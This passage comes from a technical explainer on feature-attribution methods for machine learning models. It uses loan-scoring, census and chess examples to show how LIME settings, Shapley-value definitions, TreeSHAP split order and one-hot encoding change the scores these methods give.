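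Changing one feature at a time also misses features when either one is enough to produce the output. In the earlier model that flags anyone who rents or has missed a payment, both features score zero for an applicant who has done both, just as their gradients did. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences* describes the same problem with two neighbouring motifs when either is enough to switch on a gene, and *Deep Learning for Elucidating Modifications to RNA* notes it for proteins that have several binding sites on one RNA molecule. When a model requires both features, the scores overstate their combined effect. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output can only fall by 1.

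Changing features in pairs would reveal the backup, but for 145 letters it takes 93,960 runs. Removing larger units takes fewer. *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* disrupts whole motifs in the input to AlphaGenome, a large DNA sequence model, and sorts them into activating, repressive and neutral. This accounts for letters that back each other up within one motif, but two motifs that back each other up would still both look neutral.

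### Removing pieces from a board

Chess engines can evaluate most positions with a piece missing, which makes chess a convenient test of deletion. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses deletion to explain why an engine chose a particular move. In one example, the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse, so plain deletion marks it as important. The deletion score measures how much the value of the position depends on the queen, not why the engine moved the bishop.

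Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), compares moves with one another. It converts the engine's values Q(s, a) for each move a in position s into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Δp is the fall in the chosen move's share when a piece is removed. If removing the queen lowers the value of every move equally, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero. K = 1/(1 + D) accounts for side effects, where D measures how much the removal changes the relative shares of the other moves. The score is 2KΔp/(K + Δp). With Δp = 0.4, a piece scores 0.57 if the other moves keep their relative shares (D = 0), but 0.31 if D = 3. The formula uses only moves that are legal both before and after the removal, so it gives no score for the piece that makes the move.

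Puri and colleagues showed 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings of 1600 to 2000. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, and 41% and 25% with maps from two older deletion methods. Players therefore did worse with the older methods' maps than with no map. Their paper describes the method with 25% as slightly more helpful than no map, which contradicts its own figures. SARFA's maps also agreed best with the choices of three experts who marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. Both tests favor maps that highlight the solution as people see it, but an engine could find the same move by a different calculation.

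*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) objects to perturbing chess positions because moving a single piece usually changes the nature of the position. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) notes that changing one or two stones in Go can reverse the result. The engine's evaluation of the altered board can still be correct, but a player may learn little from it about the original game. Deleting pieces also can't give the king a score, because no engine can evaluate a board without a king. Spinnato gives an example from a 2015 tournament game in which the best move is a king move.

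Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, instead made missing information a normal input by training neural networks to play Connect Four with the colours of randomly chosen pieces hidden. The networks could still see which fields were occupied, so they could always find a legal move. This training weakened their play, as a network that saw every colour in training won 94% of games against a search program, while one trained with up to half the colours hidden won 66%.

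The researchers then held a tournament in which each attribution method chose half of the colours to show the network before it moved. SmoothGrad had the weakest results, possibly because adding noise to a board doesn't produce other valid boards. Even a network trained with up to all of the colours hidden gave essentially random outputs in many positions once more than half were missing. The best move is unclear when so little is known, so the training objective hardly constrained the network's behaviour there.

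Another option is to alter the network's internal representation of the board instead of the input. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) did this one tile at a time for a network that predicts Othello moves. For a network trained only to make legal moves, the resulting map highlighted exactly the tiles that made the predicted move legal. The rules of Othello determine which tiles these are, so this is better evidence than agreement with human players.

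### How LIME explains a row of a table

LIME changes many features at once and uses regression to separate their effects. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default version for continuous columns, which works as follows:

1. Split each column at the quartiles of the training data, which gives four bins, and record the mean and standard deviation of the values in each bin.
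2. Create an artificial row. For each column, pick one of the four bins with equal probability, then draw a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the edges of the bin.
3. Translate the artificial row into indicators, with a 1 for each column whose value is in the same bin as the applicant's and a 0 for the others.
4. Run the model on the artificial row and give the row the weight exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of columns with a 0 and ν is the kernel width.
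5. Repeat this for 5,000 rows, then fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's outputs from the indicators. The coefficients are the scores.

Suppose the quartiles divide age into 17–28, 29–37, 38–48 and 49 or over. Ann is 30, so an artificial applicant aged 36 gets a 1 for age. Artificial applicants aged 28 and 80 both get a 0 and count as equally far from her in age. Ann's chart shows a score for "age between 29 and 37". LIME fits a ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients, but the penalty makes almost no difference with 5,000 rows and the usual weights.

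The explanation is less local than LIME's name suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) for d columns. With that width, a row that differs from Ann's in every column still has about half the weight of an identical row. LIME also draws each column separately, so the artificial rows lose the correlation between closely related columns, such as age and years of work experience.

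### When the kernel width decides the score

Two yes/no features are enough to show the effect of the width ν. Suppose the applicant is at (1, 1) and LIME samples the four possible inputs equally often. Each changed feature multiplies a row's weight by w = exp(−1/(2ν²)).

| Input | Weight | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | w | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | w | 0 | 1 | 1 |
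| (0, 0) | w² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AND outputs 1 if both features are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. An XOR model might flag an application when exactly one of two databases lists the applicant's address.

With these weights, the two features are uncorrelated, so the fitted coefficient for the first feature is the weighted average output when that feature is 1, minus the weighted average output when it is 0. In both groups, the second feature is 1 for a share p = 1/(1 + w) of the group's weight. For AND, the averages are p and 0, so the coefficient is p. For OR, they are 1 and p, which gives 1 − p. For XOR, they are 1 − p and p, which gives 1 − 2p. The second feature has the same coefficient by symmetry.

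| w | p | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| near 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 0 | near −1 |

As w approaches 0, the scores approach those from changing one feature at a time, so again neither feature appears to matter for OR. At w = 1, the scores for OR are sensible, but those for XOR are zero even though changing either feature would reverse the model's decision. Only the width differs between rows of the table, with the same model and applicant throughout.

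A poor surrogate fit gives some warning that the coefficients may mislead. For XOR at w = 1, the regression predicts 0.5 for every input and explains none of the variation in the model's output, so an analyst who checks the fit would see that the zero coefficients don't mean the features are irrelevant. KernelSHAP fits a similar regression but uses a fixed weighting rule, so there is no width to choose.

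### What the bins do

Garreau and von Luxburg derived the scores that LIME approaches as the number of artificial rows grows. Some of their results are reassuring. Features that the model doesn't use get a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. For a linear model, each score is proportional to the model's own coefficient λ:

score = λ · (mean of the applicant's bin − average of the other bins' means)

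The factor in brackets depends on the number of bins, so a feature's score can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose λ = 1, the feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the applicant's value is 1. With four bins, the value falls in the bin from 0 to 5, which has a mean of 2.5. The other bins have means of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, so the score is 3.33. With five bins, the value falls in the middle bin, which has a mean of 0. The means of the other bins also average 0, so the score is zero. The researchers confirmed this with a linear model of ten features. When they switched from four bins to five, all ten scores fell to nearly zero.

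LIME also gives the same explanation, apart from noise, to any two applicants who fall in the same bin for every column. A model might treat people under 35 differently, but Ann, at 30, would get the same scores as a 36-year-old whose other bins all matched hers. A small change that crosses a bin edge, however, can change the score a lot. In the four-bin example, moving the applicant's value from 4.9 to 5.1 raises the score from 3.33 to 10, while the linear model's output rises by only 0.2.

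In default LIME, the kernel width doesn't affect a linear model's scores. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) studied a variant that weights rows by their actual distance from the input, where some widths make an important feature's score vanish. The width can also affect scores in default LIME when the model is nonlinear. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a kernel regression model trained on wine data, one feature's score changed sign as the width varied. They recommend large widths because the scores settle there. But at large widths nearly all rows count equally, and the features in XOR score zero, so a stable score doesn't necessarily describe how the model behaves near the input.

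LIME makes a different error on decision trees. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on two features, with data spread evenly over a square from −10 to 10 in each feature. The target had a bump in one region and was flat elsewhere. They used LIME to explain three inputs. One was near the bump, and its scores were high, as expected. The other two were far from the bump, where the tree's output was flat, but their first feature fell in the same bin as the bump. LIME still gave that feature a high score for both.

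To see why, suppose a loan model outputs 1 for people in the second age quartile and the top income quartile, and 0 for everyone else. If all rows have equal weight, an applicant who meets both conditions gets 0.25 for age and 0.25 for income. An applicant in the same age quartile but the bottom income quartile gets 0.25 for age and −0.08 for income. Changing only the second applicant's age could not alter the output, but age still gets a positive score because some artificial rows keep the applicant's age bin and draw a top income. At the default kernel width, the age score is 0.32 for the first applicant and 0.23 for the second, so weighting the rows reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

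LIME's scores for a sum of models are the sum of its scores for each model, so the error carries over to random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Garreau and von Luxburg expect the error to be less visible with many columns, because fewer inputs then line up with any one region. They suggest that basing the weights on the actual values might fix it.

### Deleting words at random

LIME for text needs no bins, because each word is either present or absent. For a text with d distinct words, it picks a number s from 1 to d at random, then deletes s randomly chosen words wherever they occur. If "good" appears ten times and LIME selects it, all ten disappear. The weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted:

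weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

With the default width of 0.25, a review with half its words removed still gets a weight of about 0.50. LIME therefore fits much of its regression to texts that nobody would write. A model that only counts words may handle these texts well, but a language model that depends on word order was trained on few texts like them.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) studies models that depend only on which words a text contains and how often. One model outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave high scores to those three words and scores near zero to the rest. The paper also studies linear models that use TF-IDF values, which are higher for words that are frequent in the text but rare in the whole collection. For these models,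 LIME scored each word at about 1.36 times its true contribution, which is its coefficient multiplied by its TF-IDF value. The factor is above 1 because the values are normalised, so deleting some words raises the values of the others.

The kernel width matters for text as well. In one example, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1, suggesting that it lowered the prediction, but a positive score at widths above 0.2, including the default. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

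### One-hot columns and declared categories

If an analyst gives LIME a one-hot table without saying which columns belong together, it varies each column separately. Suppose 15 occupations are equally common and LIME sets each column to 1 with probability 1/15. About 36% of the artificial people then have no occupation, 38% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. The regression gives all of these rows weight, so the scores partly reflect the model's predictions for people who can't exist.

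The fix is to give LIME the original occupation column, declare it categorical, and one-hot encode it inside the function that calls the model, as Patel did with the census data. LIME then draws one occupation per artificial person, and the occupation indicator records whether it matches the applicant's. Declaring each of the 15 one-hot columns categorical doesn't help, because LIME still draws them separately.

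Telling LIME which columns are categorical keeps each value valid, but the row as a whole can still be impossible. The census table records both marital status and family relationship, so LIME can create a row for a husband who has never married. The score also becomes coarser, because it compares the applicant's occupation with a mixture of all the others and doesn't show which change of occupation would matter.

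### Different scores from the same input

LIME's scores vary from run to run because it samples rows at random. For the two-feature models at w = 1, the standard deviation of an AND score is 0.5/√n for n samples, or 0.007 with the default 5,000. For XOR it is 1/√n, or 0.014.

This noise is small compared with a score of 0.5, but it can change a ranking. Suppose two features have true scores of 0.10 and 0.09, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.014. LIME would rank them in the wrong order in about 31% of runs. The error rate falls to 16% with 20,000 samples and to 2% with 80,000.

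Narrow kernels make the noise worse because they give most rows very little weight. With 12 yes/no features and w = 0.25, 5,000 weighted rows carry about as much information as 125 rows with equal weights. An analyst who wants a more local explanation therefore needs many more samples.

The available guarantees don't help much in choosing the number of samples. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the scores converge with enough samples, but for 12 columns, four bins and a maximum error of 0.1, their worst-case formula requires more than 10²⁰. In their experiments, scores from 1,000 to 5,000 samples matched the theory closely. They ran LIME 100 times on most inputs and plotted the spread, which is a practical way to check whether a ranking is stable. Fixing the random seed makes a chart reproducible but hides the spread, because every run repeats the same draw.

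Short texts allow an exact solution. A text with 12 distinct words has 4,096 possible combinations of present and absent words, fewer than LIME's default number of samples. Running the model on all of them and weighting each by how often LIME would draw it removes the sampling noise. A review with 35 distinct words has about 34 billion combinations, so sampling is unavoidable.

More samples can't correct errors that come from the bins, the width or the linear surrogate. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on thousands of artificial models with known feature contributions. SHAP did best overall, but every method became less accurate as the models gained features and interactions between them.

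## Shapley values and the replacement of absent features

Shapley values average each feature's effect over every combination of the other features with fixed weights, so unlike LIME, they don't require a kernel width. But the user still has to define the model's output when some features are absent, a decision that Sarpong and Commey call "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this kind of attribution.

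### From coalitions to scores

A value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Such a set is a coalition. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The score is therefore the average of this change over random orderings, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains.

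As an example, take the model f = X·[Z = a]. X is 1 for applicants who have missed a payment and 0 for the rest. Z is one of three kinds of housing, a, b or c, where a means renting, and [Z = a] is 1 for renters and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, the three kinds of housing are equally common, and X and Z are independent. The applicant has X = 1 and Z = a, so the model outputs 1. For each coalition, v is the average output over the absent features:

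| Features present | v |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6 |
| X | 1/3 |
| Z | 1/2 |
| X and Z | 1 |

If X joins first, it adds 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. If it joins after Z, it adds 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. X's score is the average of the two, 1/3. Z adds 1/3 if it joins first and 2/3 if it joins second, so it scores 1/2. The scores add up to 5/6, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 1/6. Z scores more because renting is less common than a missed payment, so learning that the applicant rents raises the expected output further. One-hot encoding Z and scoring its columns separately can change these scores without changing any prediction.

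The Shapley formula also gives credit to both features in the model that flags anyone who rents or has missed a payment, where changing one feature at a time gave each a score of zero. With an applicant who has done neither as the baseline, the first feature added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each feature a score of 1/2.

### What the axioms guarantee

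Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms. Efficiency, also called completeness, requires the scores to add up to v for all features minus v for none. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every coalition. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of two value functions to equal the sum of the scores for each function, so an analyst can explain a boosted model tree by tree and add up the results.

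Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the case for SHAP partly on a proof that only Shapley values satisfy a certain list of axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the list wrongly left out symmetry as redundant. Their counterexample is a method that adds the features in one fixed order. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where ones are very rare in the data, this method gives almost all the credit to x₃, while Shapley values give each feature about a third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) closes this gap by proving uniqueness with a restricted symmetry axiom.

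The uniqueness of Shapley values doesn't determine which value function v to use, because the axioms apply to v and not to the model f. Take f = x₁ + x₂ for two independent yes/no features, and suppose 90% of applicants have x₁ = 1 and 50% have x₂ = 1. At (1, 1), x₁ scores 0.1 and x₂ scores 0.5, although both have the same weight in f. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, find it reasonable, because a value further from the average explains more of the difference from the average output.

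Averaging over coalitions can also hide differences between features. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar et al. (2020) consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with a mean of zero, as handcrafted columns have after standardisation. The average output is zero if any feature is absent, so it changes only when the last feature is added. Each feature is last equally often, so they all get equal credit. For a person with standardised income 3 and age 0.1, the output is 0.3 and each feature scores 0.15, even though one value is 30 times the other.

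The scores also reflect parts of the model that did not produce the prediction. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2022) proves this for a model that switches between two linear formulas. Suppose a lender's model outputs income for renters and savings for owners. Income and savings are both centred on zero, half of applicants rent, and all three features are independent. A renter with income 1 and savings 2 gets an output of 1 from income alone, but the Shapley values are 0.75 for income, 0.5 for savings and −0.25 for housing. Savings get credit because coalitions without housing average over both renters and owners, and savings determine the output for owners. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that exact Shapley values can even rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

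### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the scores by fitting a regression to a sample of coalitions. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give a full account of the procedure:

1. Draw a coalition at random. The probability of a coalition with s features is proportional to (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.
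2. For every background row, build an altered row that keeps the applicant's values for the features in the coalition and takes all other values from the background row.
3. Run the model on the altered rows and average the outputs. This average is the estimate of v(S).
4. After drawing enough coalitions, fit a linear regression that predicts v(S) from 0/1 indicators of which features were present. The coefficients are the scores.

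The regression must match v exactly for the empty and full coalitions, so the scores satisfy completeness no matter how few coalitions the software samples. If the regression includes every coalition at its proper weight, the coefficients equal the exact Shapley values.

The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 12 features, a given coalition of one feature is 252 times as likely to be drawn as a given coalition of six. Coalitions of one or eleven features make up about 36% of all draws. With Patel's settings for the census table, each explanation takes 60,000 model outputs. Using every coalition would take 163,840, less than three times as many. The choice of background rows would then be the only source of random variation.

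Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the average output among people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. Step 2 instead fills in the absent features with values from background rows, which needn't resemble the applicant, and averages the output. The two averages agree if the features are independent, which is rare in real tables. Aas and colleagues treat step 2 as an approximation that needs improving, while Janzing and colleagues think step 2 is right and the definition is wrong.

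### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute scores without sampling coalitions. It exists in two forms that can give different answers.

The path-dependent form needs no background data. It follows the applicant's branch when a split uses a present feature, but when the feature is absent it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. It therefore captures only some of the relations between features, and which ones it captures depends on the order of the splits.

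For example, a tree might output 1 only if two yes/no features are both 1. In the training data, 40% of rows are (1, 1), 40% are (0, 0), and each mixed combination makes up 10%. The tree splits on x₁ first and looks at x₂ only if x₁ is 1. To explain the input (1, 1), TreeSHAP needs v for each set of present features. When only x₁ is present, it follows x₁ = 1 and uses the share of rows at that node with x₂ = 1, which is 0.8. When only x₂ is present, it uses the share of all rows with x₁ = 1, which is 0.5. With v = 0.4 for no features and 1 for both, x₁ scores 0.45 and x₂ scores 0.15. A tree that splits on x₂ first computes the same function, but the scores swap. Computing v with either step 2 of KernelSHAP or Lundberg and Lee's definition treats both features alike and gives each a score of 0.3.

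*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports such reversals in two trees that computed the same function and fit the data about equally well. It also shows that more data doesn't remove the problem. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so the order of a tree's splits could determine which reasons they receive.

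Amoukou and colleagues measured the error of path-dependent TreeSHAP on a random forest trained on 10,000 rows with five features, each pair with a correlation of 0.7. They compared its scores with the true Shapley values under Lundberg and Lee's definition, which they could compute because they had generated the data. TreeSHAP's relative errors, summed over the five features, averaged 3.31, or about 66% per feature. Their own estimator, which requires a feature's value to fall within the range of a tree leaf instead of matching the applicant's value exactly, had a total error of 0.90. TreeSHAP did well when the features were independent, and it was faster, taking 3.3 seconds for 1,000 census predictions against 64 seconds for their estimator.

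The interventional form computes the same average over background rows as step 2 of KernelSHAP, but does so exactly for all coalitions. Its running time is proportional to the number of background rows, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of that number. Using 10,000 rows instead of 100 therefore takes about 100 times as long and cuts the error to about a tenth.

### Three ways to fill in a missing value

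Most value functions in use follow one of three rules for absent features:

| Rule | v(S) |
|---|---|
| Baseline replacement | the output for one row that has the applicant's values for S and the baseline's values for the rest |
| Marginal replacement | the average output over many such rows, with the rest taken from background data regardless of S |
| Conditional replacement | the average output over people who have the applicant's values for S |

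Many papers call marginal replacement "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional replacement "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of the input space where real data lie.

Marginal scores are the average of baseline scores over the background rows. Both rules insert only values that occur in some row, so they never produce fractional category values, and they give the risk models ab and a²b³ equal scores. The rules can still combine values that no person has together.

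A single baseline allows a targeted comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender explaining a refusal could choose a baseline that shares the applicant's age and other unchangeable features. Those features then score zero, and the whole difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline is attributed to features the applicant could change. A reader who doesn't know the baseline might wrongly conclude that the model ignores age.

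### A copied column

Conditional replacement can give credit to a column that the model never reads. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the model is f = x₁, a second column x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half. For a person with x₁ = x₂ = 1, marginal replacement gives v = 1/2 when only x₂ is present, because x₁ still varies. Conditional replacement gives v = 1, because everyone with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1. As a result, marginal replacement assigns the full 1/2 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, while conditional replacement assigns 1/4 to each.

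Marginal replacement has the opposite weakness. Since the columns are identical, many formulas make the same prediction for every person:

| Model | Marginal scores (x₁, x₂) | Conditional scores (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | (1.5, −1) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The marginal scores accurately describe each formula. But training on these data can't select one formula over another based on its predictions, so the −1 for x₂ may be an accident of the training procedure.

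Conditional scores depend instead on which columns the analyst chooses to explain. Kumar and colleagues derive this for two features A and B and a copy C of B. Suppose f = A·B, where A and B are independent and each is 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest. At (1, 1), explaining only A and B gives each 0.375. Explaining all three columns gives 0.417 to A and 0.167 each to B and C. A's score rises, and B and C together get 0.333, less than B got alone, although the model is the same. If B is a protected characteristic and C a perfect stand-in for it, two fairness audits of one model could produce different figures because they list different columns.

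Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, observed the effect in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model had no access to body mass index, but when they added it to the list of features to explain, it received credit under conditional replacement and the other features' scores fell. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a model can rely on a protected characteristic through other columns, but they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such columns.

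### A derived column

Handcrafted tables often contain a column computed from other columns. Consider an applicant with an income of $40,000, debts of $20,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.5. A background row has an income of $100,000, debts of $10,000 and a ratio of 0.1. Replacing only the applicant's income produces an impossible applicant who earns $100,000 and owes $20,000 but has a ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.2. In this example, every coalition except the empty and full ones produces such a contradiction.

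The scores then depend on how the model computes the ratio. Suppose one model flags applicants whose ratio column exceeds 0.4, and another divides debt by income and applies the same threshold. They agree on every real applicant. With the background row as the baseline, the ratio column scores 1 in the first model, and income and debt score 0. In the second model, income and debt score 1/2 each and the ratio column scores 0. Conditional replacement gives the two models identical scores because it uses their outputs only for real applicants.

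These two formulas behave predictably on impossible rows, but a boosted model trained on all three columns could output almost anything for them. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by explaining only income and debt and recalculating the ratio inside the function that calls the model. Even then, the altered rows may pair a low income with debts that nobody on that income has.

### Estimating the conditional average

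Conditional replacement avoids impossible rows in theory, but it requires estimating the average output for each coalition from limited data. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious method, averaging over only the training rows that match the applicant on all present features, fails when matches are scarce. If each of the applicant's values is unique in the data, the first feature added to the coalition identifies the applicant and receives all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features get equal scores, whatever the model computes.

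Sundararajan and Najmi tested matching, in which absent features take their values from records that agree on the present features. They used records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, and a linear model that had kept only three of them. Matching gave nonzero scores to the seven unused features. With a tiny amount of noise in the data, all ten features would get the same score. Counting nearby values as matches helped, but the scores changed with the distance allowed, and they found no clear way to choose that distance.

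Matching works better for discrete columns because their values repeat. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) used matching successfully on survey data with ten yes/no questions about drug use, which have only 1,024 possible combinations of answers. But 12 columns with ten categories each have a trillion possible combinations, so most coalitions with several features would have few matches or none.

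Aas and colleagues instead model how the features vary together, for example with a multivariate normal distribution, or weight the training rows by how close they are to the applicant on the present features. In a simulation with ten skewed, correlated features, KernelSHAP had an average error of 1.182 and path-dependent TreeSHAP 1.181. Using nearby rows for small coalitions and a normal distribution for large ones reduced the error to 0.199. Categorical features are harder to handle because they have no natural distance and don't follow a normal distribution. Aas and colleagues suggest one-hot columns or learned embeddings, but warn that a feature with hundreds of categories produces very many columns.

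They also applied the method to a mortgage-default model with 28 handcrafted columns, such as the average, maximum and standard deviation of a customer's daily account balances. They added up the scores within 12 groups of related columns, because many columns summarise the same series and are therefore strongly related. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under conditional replacement lowered it most under KernelSHAP. The true scores are unknown here, but the two explanations differed only in how absent features were replaced.

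Frye and colleagues train a second network instead of modelling the features. It receives rows with some features masked and learns to predict the original model's output, so its predictions approach the conditional average. On the drug data, its mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the best possible 0.0436, while marginal replacement had an error of 0.0634. On census data, the error was 0.0250 for the second network and 0.0344 for marginal replacement. The explanation then depends on the second network, and the analyst has to train a new one for each model they want to explain.

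### The dispute over the right replacement

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement with an argument from causal inference. A model's inputs cause its output, and an analyst can set those inputs directly. Typing a different income into a loan model doesn't change the applicant's job or debts. The expected output after setting some inputs and letting the others vary as usual is the marginal average. The analyst doesn't need to know how income affects debt in the world, because the argument concerns only the program. By this reasoning, a column that the program never reads can't have contributed to the output, so it is a mistake to give it credit, as conditional replacement can.

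Frye and colleagues reply that setting inputs to impossible combinations isn't a controlled experiment, because the model's behaviour there is untested. They built data with 20 features that were all noisy copies of one hidden 0/1 value, except that in the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Marginal replacement failed to rank them highest for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement mixes values from different rows, which created new outliers that the model also flagged. This is a hard test for marginal replacement, since the model's whole task is to detect rows whose values don't fit together.

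It is still better evidence than the simulations in which each side judges its method by its own standard. Janzing and colleagues compared scores for linear models with each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is what marginal replacement computes by definition. Aas and colleagues took conditional Shapley values as the truth, as did Amoukou and colleagues. These experiments can test how accurately a method estimates its target but not which target is right.

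The two sides also disagree about fairness audits. Frye and colleagues compared two networks that predict income from census data and make the same prediction for 98.5% of people. One responds to the sex column, and the other barely depends on it directly. Marginal replacement gave sex a score of zero in the second network, while conditional replacement gave the two networks similar scores. The zero correctly describes the second network's direct use of the column, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether men and women get different predictions, because other columns carry much of the same information. Kumar and colleagues report that researchers have shown a biased model can receive innocuous LIME and SHAP explanations because these methods rely on unsupported inputs.

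Chen and colleagues argue that the right replacement depends on the purpose. For rejected loan applicants, they favour marginal replacement. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. But their model was a logistic regression, for which the marginal score equals the change in log-odds from setting a feature to its average, so this ranking was bound to do better. The test also changes each feature independently of the others, which a real applicant often can't do.

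The researchers favour conditional replacement for scientific discovery. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to use one gene from a group of related genes and leave out the others. Conditional scores were distributed across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. But marginal scores did about as well when the researchers trained a different linear model that spreads its coefficients over related genes. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

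An experiment with the drug survey supports this reading of conditional scores. Frye and colleagues trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of questions and measured how much accuracy each question added. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten questions. Conditional scores thus show which columns carry information about the outcome, including columns that a particular model does not need.

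Recent work mostly accepts that the two rules answer different questions. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal replacement for debugging a model and conditional replacement for measuring how well features predict under the observed data. They also describe a compromise that sets inputs as marginal replacement does but uses only realistic combinations. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

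Kumar and colleagues doubt that matching the rule to the purpose is enough, because marginal replacement always needs the model's output on unrealistic rows and conditional replacement always needs an extra model of the data. Some researchers add causal knowledge instead. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orderings in which causes join before their effects, so a copied column gets no credit if it joins after its original. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) estimates a feature's total effect and splits it into a direct part and a part that passes through other features. Income could then get credit both for its direct effect and for its effect through the debt-to-income ratio. The analyst has to supply the causal relations, which are simple for a ratio computed from two columns but much less certain for age, occupation and savings.

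## How encoding, binning and grouping change the scores

A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be added, so it depends on how many features there are. If the software treats each one-hot column as a separate feature, every score can change, even for features that were not re-encoded.

### One category as three columns

In the earlier model f = X·[Z = a], X = 1 means that an applicant has missed a payment, and Z = a means that they rent. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, and the three kinds of housing are equally common and independent of X. An applicant who had missed a payment and rented scored 1/3 for X and 1/2 for housing.

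Now suppose three one-hot columns replace the housing feature, so that this applicant has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0. Under conditional replacement, the expected output depends on the chance that the applicant rents, given the columns already present. Column a alone makes renting certain. Column b alone rules out one kind of housing and leaves a 1/2 chance of renting. Columns b and c together leave only renting. The amount that X adds depends on which columns joined before it:

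| Columns present when X joins | Chance of renting | Share of orderings | Increase from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 3/12 | 1/6 |
| only b or only c | 1/2 | 2/12 | 1/4 |
| a, or both b and c | 1 | 7/12 | 1/2 |

The weighted average of the last column is 3/8, so X's score rises from 1/3 to 3/8. With three columns, the kind of housing is already certain when X joins in 7/12 of the orderings, up from half when housing was a single feature.

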